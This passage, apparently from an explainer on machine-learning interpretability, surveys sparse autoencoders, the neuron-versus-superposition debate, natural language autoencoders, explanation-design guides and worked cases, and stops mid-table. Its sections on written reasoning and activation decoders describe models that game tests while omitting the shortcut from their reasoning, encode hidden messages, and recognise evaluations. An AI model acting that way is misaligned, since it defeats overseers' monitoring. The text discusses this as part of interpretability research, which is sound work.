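The network computes with neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons would need no translation. But many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who studied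 only neuron 1 would find that it responds to both cats and chairs.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds derived features

A sparse autoencoder, the component that FaCT inserts into an image classifier, is a small network that tries to recover such combinations. Unlike TCAV, it doesn't need an analyst to supply the concepts. Researchers train it as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations *x* of one layer for every token.
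2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature activations, $f_k$, none of them negative.
3. A decoder multiplies each $f_k$ by that feature's direction, $d_k$, and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the feature activations.

In symbols, with *b* for a constant offset and λ for the weight of the penalty,

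$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k d_k, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations exactly from the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also use the third direction alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second option, which has a lower penalty and one active feature instead of two. Every direction must have the same length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the feature activations.

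The penalty therefore rests on the assumption that few active features make a better description than many. It doesn't require those features to mean anything to a person, and whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is left unexplained. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams made different dictionaries of the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the label.

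### Example texts and labels

The texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature serve as its prototypes, and a label is a guess about what they have in common. A dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels. Automatic labels for the same feature can differ. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such dictionaries, lists several for one feature of the open model Qwen3-32B. One is "the impact, the most, the risks", another describes common words such as "the" and "is", and a third mentions words that often begin sentences.

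The strongest examples also leave out a unit's weaker responses, much as a set of prototypes leaves out unusual cases. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the word "boat" was about to follow. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

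### Are neurons understandable after all?

The *Titanic* neuron comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that reopened the argument about units in October 2026. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. These extra cases matter because almost any two pictures have something in common, so a label is more credible if it also fits pictures that were not used to choose it.

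Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, whereas superposition would predict neurons that mix unrelated things. The experiment is good evidence that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret, at least in image classifiers.

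Cammarata proposes that most apparent mixtures in language model neurons come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

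In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, interpretable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure and the later 90% are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning, though the measure had changed along with the tools. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one meaning.

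In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a later companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given that description, another language model was right 95% of the time when judging whether the neuron would fire on a given passage.

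That figure comes from an easy test, because the comparison passages were random. Few random passages mention ships, so even a vague description such as "travel by sea" would score well for the *Titanic* neuron. In a harder test, the judge would have to separate passages about the *Titanic* from passages about other shipwrecks. The judge was also a language model, so the result doesn't show that people could use the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

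*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. It uses the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a change inside the network would make more likely. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on the texts that make the neuron fire doesn't mention the name.

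Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure would not count a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times. The J-lens can also give wrong readings. It averages over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding those positions.

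### The case for derived features

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", IBTimes UK reports. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This objection matters to anyone who relies on a label, because a reader told that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself", however natural the link was during training.

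Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also assume that polysemantic neurons are widespread, and use several AI agents to describe each neuron's different meanings. Other critics doubt how much a better unit would achieve. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both spoke before the companion paper came out. Its tests partly answer Potts, but not Hilton, because describing each neuron still doesn't explain how neurons work together.

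The best unit to interpret may depend on the part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a stream only 1,600 numbers wide, so compression is needed far more in the stream than in the neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret neurons directly but would still need derived features for the stream.

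Which features work best may also depend on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. A developer with plenty of labelled examples would therefore do better to train a classifier for detection, while an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for could start with neurons.

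Explanations that use neurons also don't seem to be longer than those that use sparse-autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of units as these features, so explaining one output need not take more of them. But a single unit can still be hard to understand. Cammarata describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. This neuron may have one meaning, but few readers would recognise it as a familiar chunk.

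### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph is a local explanation that shows how the active units led to one output. Its nodes are tokens and either neurons or derived features, and each link shows how much one node contributed to another. Suppose someone asks a model which state Denver is in. A "Denver" unit with an activation of 4 contributes 2 to a "Colorado" unit through a link of strength 0.5. A "US state" unit contributes 1 more, so the "Colorado" unit's activation is 3. If its link to the output has strength 2, it adds 6 points to the score for the word "Colorado", and 4 of those points come through the "Denver" unit. Software drops the weak links to make the graph readable, and researchers then switch off some of the units to check that the output changes.

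The link strengths may hold only for this prompt. In many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two quantities, one of which acts as a gate. An earlier unit can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and none on another, just as high debt raised the loan score for non-owners but not for owners.

A graph can also miss alternative routes to the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Switching off one unit may therefore leave the answer unchanged even if that unit normally helps produce it. Encouragingly, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

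Some behaviour is too rare to appear in a handful of prompts. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode. They found such modes by tracing the circuits around a neuron on many texts and grouping similar circuits. Each group is in effect a cohort explanation of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

A dictionary of features or neurons covers the whole model but doesn't show how they combine. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could inspect them all to rule out such combinations. To support a global claim about a circuit, researchers have to test it on varied prompts, including ones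 chosen to disprove it.

The leading teams now give less priority to complete global explanations. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change by Anthropic's team, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

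### Written reasoning as a local explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is the easiest local explanation to read. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can affect the answer, because the model produces it first and then uses it as input. But the network also computes a great deal that it never writes down, and training could widen the gap between the written reasoning and the network's computation.

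Suppose developers try to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The developers could not tell which had happened from the reasoning alone, so they would have to check the code.

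More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A shortcut that appears in the written reasoning is useful evidence, but a monitor can't conclude that the model took no shortcut just because none appears.

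### Translating internal activity into text

Lindsey cites this loss of visibility as one reason to inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey's team has found it easier to translate activations into text than to fully explain the network's mechanisms. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rewrites an activation and then rebuilds it, but it uses sentences in place of a list of features:

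1. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Nobody knows the true meaning of an activation, so there is no correct description to train on. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a description instead counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. If a description reads "the user is a tired nurse" and the second copy rebuilds the activation from "nurse" alone, "tired" could be false without affecting the reward. The two copies could also come to use a turn of phrase as a code for information a human reader would not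 notice. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem when a concept's score leaks information that its name doesn't cover.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models the team tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The team checked such findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it. This benchmark tests usefulness more directly than a reconstruction score does, although the users were AI agents, not people.

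*LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about activations, using data that pair activations with questions and answers. An auditor can then ask about a specific matter instead of waiting for a description to mention it. But researchers had to generate the training answers, which are only approximate labels.

Free text doesn't fit any of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three forms of chunk. It isn't a raw feature or a prototype, and unlike a derived feature, it has no fixed definition and no score. "The user is a nurse who doubts the dose" contains at least two claims, one about the user's job and one about what the user believes, and relates them. A dictionary would need several features to express the same content, and might still not show who doubts what. It therefore makes more sense to treat each claim as a chunk than to treat the whole description as one. An auditor can then test the claims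 separately, for example by changing the user's job in the prompt and checking whether that part of the description changes. A single faithfulness score for the whole text could mislead, because a description can be right about the job and wrong about the doubt.

### Explanation through dialogue

A language model can answer questions about itself, so it can adapt an explanation to the user, whereas a written description is the same for every reader. Been Kim, who drew up the 2017 lists of dimensions with Doshi-Velez, proposes using this ability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), written with Hewitt and colleagues. The paper describes a conversation in which the model works out what the user understands and uses this to help the user understand the model. It contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, such as sparse autoencoders and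 attribution graphs, which examine the network's internals.

Dialogue would change how a designer uses the lists. In the 2017 scheme, someone has to estimate the user's expertise and available time beforehand and choose the scope and number of chunks to match. In a conversation, the scope and number of chunks can change from one turn to the next. A doctor could ask why a model recommended a drug, request a shorter answer, and then ask whether the same reasoning applies to children. The last question asks for a more global explanation, and the model's reply may be worded just as confidently even if it has much less basis.

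Kim and colleagues offer a research direction, not a finished method. The main risk is that the model being examined also generates the explanation. If a model omits a shortcut from its written reasoning, it may also omit it from a conversation, and the omission may be harder to notice if the model adapts well to the user. Researchers could study such dialogues by asking users to predict what the model will do on new prompts, including some where its explanation of its own behavior is wrong.

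## How does a designer choose an explanation technique for an application?

A conversational system can adjust an explanation as the user asks for more. Many other systems have a fixed display, so the development team has to decide beforehand what to show. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had chosen an explanation technique for a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons, and the most common were that a technique was easy to implement or well documented (53%) and that it was popular (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Most had used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques for it. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether the explanation was faithful or assumed that it was.

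### An order of decisions

A designer can use Doshi-Velez and Kim's dimensions as a checklist, but also needs an order in which to consider them, because early decisions rule out many techniques. The order below, which nobody has tested as a whole, combines their dimensions with advice from later guides.

1. Name the gap. Decide what a person has to check that the training objective leaves out. "Increase trust" is too vague to test, but "find out whether the classifier relies on pen marks" tells the designer what a good explanation would reveal.
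2. Name the user and the decision. A developer can change the model, a clinician can override it, and a borrower can contest the result or apply again.
3. Find out how much time the user has.
4. Set the scope: one case, a group of cases or the whole model.
5. Choose the units, preferring terms the user already knows.
6. List candidate techniques and strike out those that don't suit the data, the available access to the model or the computing budget. The list should include an inherently interpretable model.
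7. Check faithfulness by changing what the explanation names as important and seeing whether the output responds as the explanation implies.
8. Test the explanation with the intended users on their real decision, including cases where the model is wrong.

After naming the gap, a designer sometimes finds that no explanation technique is necessary. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics* (2021), Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues advise teams to try conventional checks first. They cite a study in which just showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanation methods at helping people and AI make decisions together.

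The type of data quickly narrows the choice of techniques. For a model that blocks fraudulent transactions, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) ruled out saliency maps and highlighted text because the data were tabular. That left SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, rules extracted from the model, and similar past transactions. All five work on tabular data, so the designer still has to choose among them based on who will use the explanation and for what purpose.

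Some applications need both global and local explanations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers first use a global analysis to find the variables that matter and check that the model is physically realistic. They can then use local explanations to examine critical failures or the best designs.

### Where the published guides start

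The best-known guide, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), starts from the user's question. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM and compiled the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions users ask about AI systems. Its nine categories include "Why?", "Why not?", "What if?" and "How to be that?", which means what would have to change for a different result. A table in the paper matches most of the categories to techniques. For example, "Why?" can be answered with feature attributions, rules or similar examples, and "How to be that?" with counterfactuals.

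A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the question bank into a procedure. Designers collect questions from users, group and rank them, match the top-ranked groups to techniques with engineers' help, and revise the design as users respond. The bank is a useful prompt but can't replace interviews with users. Of the 170 user questions from the original study, 46 fell outside the bank's categories, although 22 of these were specific to one product. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) later found other needs that the bank lacked and that came up repeatedly as people used an AI system.

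Valerie Chen and colleagues start from a goal that the team can measure. In their example, a data scientist wants to "debug" an object detector. After discussion, the goal narrows to checking one suspicion, that the model detects tennis rackets by looking for a person. The team can then build models with and without this fault and count how often each explanation technique lets data scientists tell the two kinds of model apart.

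Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, start by asking who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* starts with the medical task, its users and its data. The design team then chooses the AI model and how people will use it, then the explanation, and finally the evaluation. If no technique fits, the team returns to earlier choices. Innani and colleagues organise their advice for pathology around five questions: where the model looked, how much each feature contributed, whether a region really influenced the decision, why the model decided as it did, and what would reverse the prediction.

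The table applies each guide to a clinician who asks why a model flagged a patient or a slide.

| Guide | Starting point | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | The user's question | Show the main features, a rule or similar cases |
| Valerie Chen and colleagues | A measurable goal | Define what the clinician should do better, then try simple checks such as model confidence |
| Dhar and colleagues | The person | Show a ranked bar chart of SHAP values |
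| *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* | The medical task and its data | If the model's performance is not yet established, audit it before testing it as decision support |
| Innani and colleagues | The kind of question about a slide | Show concepts or similar cases, because a heatmap answers only "where" |

The guides disagree most clearly about images. The Question Bank lists saliency methods under "Why?", while Innani and colleagues argue that heatmaps show which regions matter and how much, but not why in clinical terms. Their advice is better for images, as the zebra heatmap showed. The Question Bank's answer is more reasonable for tabular data with readable column names, because those names supply much of what a heatmap leaves out.

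A guide that starts from the user's question can also lead to an explanation that satisfies the user without improving the decision. A clinician who asks "why?" may be happy with a list of features and still accept a wrong prediction. Valerie Chen and colleagues' approach would reveal this because the team must define success in advance, but it takes more work and requires cases with known answers.

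Starting from the person who will use the explanation has a different weakness, because a job title evidently doesn't settle which technique to use. Dhar and colleagues' table recommends SHAP and similar methods for developers and validators, yet their worked example gives SHAP to a clinician. They expect a good chart to make SHAP suitable for the clinician, and they describe the table as only a starting point.

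A designer can use Valerie Chen and colleagues' guide to name the gap, Liao and colleagues' to find out what users want to know, and Innani and colleagues' to distinguish questions that a heatmap conflates. None of the five guides requires the designer to show first that an inherently interpretable model would be inadequate.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining one they can't. The argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where Rudin finds that complex models often predict no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the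 results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to correct faults in the data.

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones.

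An explanation may also use different features from the model it explains. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, both of which ProPublica had included in its model. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model might not adjust properly for age and criminal history.

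Complicated models invite mistakes in use as well. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, independently, then the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the rule list *f* that minimises

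$$\text{share of cases misclassified by } f + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose three rules misclassify 34% of cases and four misclassify 33.5%. The totals are 0.37 and 0.375, so the algorithm keeps three rules.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts don't need a secret model, but it is weaker evidence that they don't need a complex one. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build.

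Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A designer can follow the weaker rule voluntarily and measure this instead of relying on general claims about accuracy.

### Replies to Rudin

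*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) accepts that interpretable models are preferable for structured data with few dimensions, but notes that some of the most important medical uses of AI rely on black boxes that process complex data such as scans. Rudin answers that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The disagreement has narrowed for large language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models.

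Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations even though these often don't match how the colleagues reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency masks than with the black box alone. That result concerns images, so it doesn't show that hospitals should use a black box with explanations for tabular data when a readable model would predict equally well.

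The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to a simple model that stands in for the whole black box. A counterfactual identifies one change that would reverse one decision, and anyone with access to the model can check this exactly. Valerie Chen and colleagues agree with Rudin that many explanations are summary statistics, but argue that these can still be useful, as an X-ray is useful without describing a patient's whole health. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on practical grounds, because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person and the calculation omits facts that are not in the database.

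For high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, it makes sense to start with an interpretable model and require evidence before abandoning it. Post-hoc techniques are still needed when no interpretable model is competitive, or when the user, such as an outside auditor, cannot replace the model.

### A bedside risk score

A hospital wants to use a risk score to warn nurses and doctors about heart-failure patients who are likely to return within 30 days of discharge. The records leave out facts that staff know, such as whether anyone will be at home to help. The explanation therefore has to show which facts the score includes, so that staff can judge whether to arrange extra care. Staff have only seconds to read it, so it should be a local explanation in a few familiar clinical terms.

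Staff might ask questions like those in Liao and colleagues' hospital study, in which nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions about a similar system. One participant wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what adjustment to the patient's care might help, and who was in the training data. The last question matters most when someone first learns to use a system, so a one-page description provided during staff training can answer it without taking up space on the alert.

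A suitable choice is a scoring system, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a few whole-number points. Suppose it gives 2 points for an admission in the past six months, 1 for poor kidney function and 1 for age over 75, and issues an alert at 3. An 80-year-old with a recent admission and healthy kidneys scores 3. The nurse can check the sum and see that living alone doesn't affect it. A developer who inspected the points could catch a dangerous pattern, such as the lower risk that the pneumonia model assigned to patients with asthma.

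Dhar and colleagues chose a SHAP bar chart for almost the same application. They assumed the hospital already had a model that performed well, and their guide is mainly about explaining black boxes. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) heterogeneous survivor bias-corrected treatment effects* (2023) describes an interpretable model for preventing readmissions that was about as accurate as black boxes. A hospital should therefore test a scoring system on its own records first. If only a black box predicts well enough, a SHAP chart with related features grouped under clinical terms is a reasonable second choice.

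Counterfactuals are a poor choice here, even though the Question Bank would suggest them for the question about adjusting care. If sicker patients tend to take a certain drug, the model may associate the drug with higher risk, and the counterfactual would then recommend stopping the drug. To find out what would help, the hospital needs a model of treatment effects. Showing similar patients is also unsuitable, because nobody can compare several medical histories in a few seconds.

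A scoring system needs no separate faithfulness check because the displayed points are the model, but the hospital should check that the data behind the points are correct. It should then give staff past cases, some with wrong scores, and record how often they notice the errors and how long they take. If only a few nurses can take part, the healthcare review recommends detailed interviews over statistics. It found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants each, which is too small a sample to support firm conclusions.

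### An audit of a lending model

An auditor has several days to find out whether a bank's model discriminates against a group of applicants. The auditor needs explanations because the bank never specified fairness, and will use them to decide whether to demand changes. They should cover both groups and individual cases, and use raw features, because a broad derived feature could hide the raw feature that matters.

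The loan model from earlier refuses only applicants who don't own a home, have high debt and have made at least two late payments. Suppose applicants belong to two groups of equal size, that 30% of group A and 70% of group B don't own a home, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The model has no information about group membership. The auditor should begin by comparing the two groups' refusal rates, which requires no explanation technique.

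| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Do not own a home | 30% | 70% |
| Refused, among owners | 0% | 0% |
| Refused, among non-owners | 12% | 12% |
| Refused, overall | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The bank refuses group B more than twice as often. Dividing applicants by home ownership, a simple cohort explanation, shows where the difference comes from, because within each cohort the groups have equal refusal rates. The auditor can check this by resubmitting every application as if the applicant did not own a home. The bank then refuses 12% of each group.

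This comparison suits an auditor when the bank won't reveal its model. If the bank does reveal it, and the model is as simple as this one, the auditor can read the formula. With a more complex model, the auditor would have to search for the right cohorts and avoid testing combinations of features that no real applicant has.

A simple model fitted to the bank's scores would be a bad choice for the reason Rudin gives. A linear model of late payments, debt and group membership would add 3.2 points for belonging to group B, although the bank's model never uses the group. The auditor might then wrongly accuse the bank of using group membership. But showing that the model doesn't use it wouldn't clear the bank, because refusal rates still differ between the groups. Whether that difference is justified depends partly on how well home ownership predicts default, which no explanation of the model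 can show.

Average SHAP values would rank home ownership among the important features but would not show how it affects each group. Counterfactuals would be more useful to a refused applicant who wants to get a loan next time. An auditor could use them only to look for isolated cases of bias. Prototypes of refused customers would expose private records.

To test whether the method works for auditors, a researcher could add a known bias to some copies of the model and see whether auditors identify those copies. Valerie Chen and colleagues propose the same design for the tennis-racket fault.

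### A pathology image classifier

Suppose a pathologist uses a classifier to help grade tumours on tissue slides and has only minutes for each slide. The main worry is that the classifier responds to something other than disease, such as a pen mark or the characteristics of one hospital's scanner. To decide whether to accept a suggested grade, the pathologist needs a local explanation in terms pathologists use, such as gland structure. The developers need evidence from many slides before the hospital adopts the system.

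An interpretable model, Rudin's first choice, is harder to obtain here. A concept bottleneck model would suit the units, but Innani and colleagues report few strong examples in pathology. The hospital might therefore use an existing network and give the pathologist similar past slides and a concept explanation from a method such as TCAV. The pathologist should first confirm that regions the model associates with "gland formation" show glands.

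A heatmap helps developers find pen marks quickly, but isn't enough for the pathologist. SHAP is unsuitable if the network works on lists of numbers computed from patches of tissue, because those numbers have no clinical meaning. Innani and colleagues reserve SHAP for models whose inputs are biological measurements, such as cell densities. Generated counterfactual images are risky because realistic tissue is difficult to produce.

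To check faithfulness, developers can apply the blurring test described earlier to both marked and unmarked regions. Random masking, as in RISE, can require thousands of model runs per slide, so developers should use it in testing before deployment and not in the daily display. The test slides should come from several hospitals and scanners.

The right technique for a difficult slide depends on why the slide is difficult. Innani and colleagues distinguish three cases. If a small change would reverse the prediction, a counterfactual can show that change. If the most similar training slides have conflicting labels, showing those slides warns the pathologist that the model has not learned a consistent pattern. If no training slide is similar, a trust score, which measures the distance to labelled examples, can flag the slide for review.

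The hospital may also decide that validation matters more than explanation. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that considered accurate reference labels, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended. A test with pathologists should therefore compare predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone, on slides that include pen marks and wrong grades.

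### The selection problem

In all three applications, a designer chose the technique. Software that offers several techniques leaves the choice to the user, who may not know what "SHAP" or "counterfactual" means. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users can't reliably work out which technique suits their question.

They describe a user's uncertainty as ω = (*x*, *y*, φ), where *x* is the input, *y* the model's output and φ what the user doesn't understand and why they want to know. Out of all available techniques *E*, only a subset *E*\*(ω) would resolve that uncertainty. The user has a question in ordinary language but must pick a technique *ê*. The selection problem occurs when the choice falls outside the useful subset:

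$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

Suppose someone who was refused a loan wants to know how to get one next time and clicks on "feature importance". The display shows that debt and home ownership mattered, but not which change would be enough for approval. The software cannot detect that this is the wrong explanation, because it received only the click, not the borrower's question.

The argument assumes that users lack this skill, but the evidence is indirect. Vlases and Morrison point out that the Question Bank exists because people need help with the matching, and that researchers who applied it found some of its questions hard to tell apart. Neither fact shows how often users choose wrongly. Vlases and Morrison propose studies to find out, and to test whether designers of AI systems have the same difficulty.

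They propose a router, a language model that classifies the user's question and calls the matching technique. They illustrate it with four techniques for medical images and use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the router. Users who know which technique they want can still select it directly.

A router lets users ask questions without technical vocabulary, but those questions can still be ambiguous. Two borrowers may both type "Why was I refused?", but one who hopes to reapply needs a counterfactual, while one who suspects discrimination needs a comparison of groups. A router that relies only on the wording can't choose correctly for both. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could prompt users for their goal before choosing, which would help if users answered accurately.

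Experiments with conversational explanations give another reason for caution. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who used a conversational interface understood the AI system slightly better, and trusted it slightly more, than those who used a dashboard of explanations. But the results suggested that a more flexible version, built on a language model, could make people rely on the system too much. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that people judging warnings about attacks on drones agreed with the AI more often when they used a conversational interface, but their decisions were no more accurate. Neither study shows whether a router would choose better techniques than users do.

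Vlases and Morrison have not compared their router with an interface that simply presents the techniques, and they call this comparison an immediate next step. A fair comparison would include a menu worded as questions, such as "What would change this result?" and "Does the model treat other groups differently?" Such a menu might solve much of the problem without a language model, and it would let users see which explanations they had not asked for.

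## Do the categories predict which explanations work?

Matching an explanation technique to a question is only worthwhile if the match affects how well people perform. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing this with a table that has a row for every real task and a column for every explanation method. Each entry would record how well people performed that task with that method, such as how accurately doctors identified pneumonia patients with the help of a shallow decision tree. They would then use matrix factorisation, a statistical technique, to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for all the entries.

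### The task-method matrix

In this invented matrix, each entry is the number of percentage points by which a method raises the share of correct decisions.

| Task | Local reasons | Similar cases | Global curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alert | 8 | 4 | 0 |
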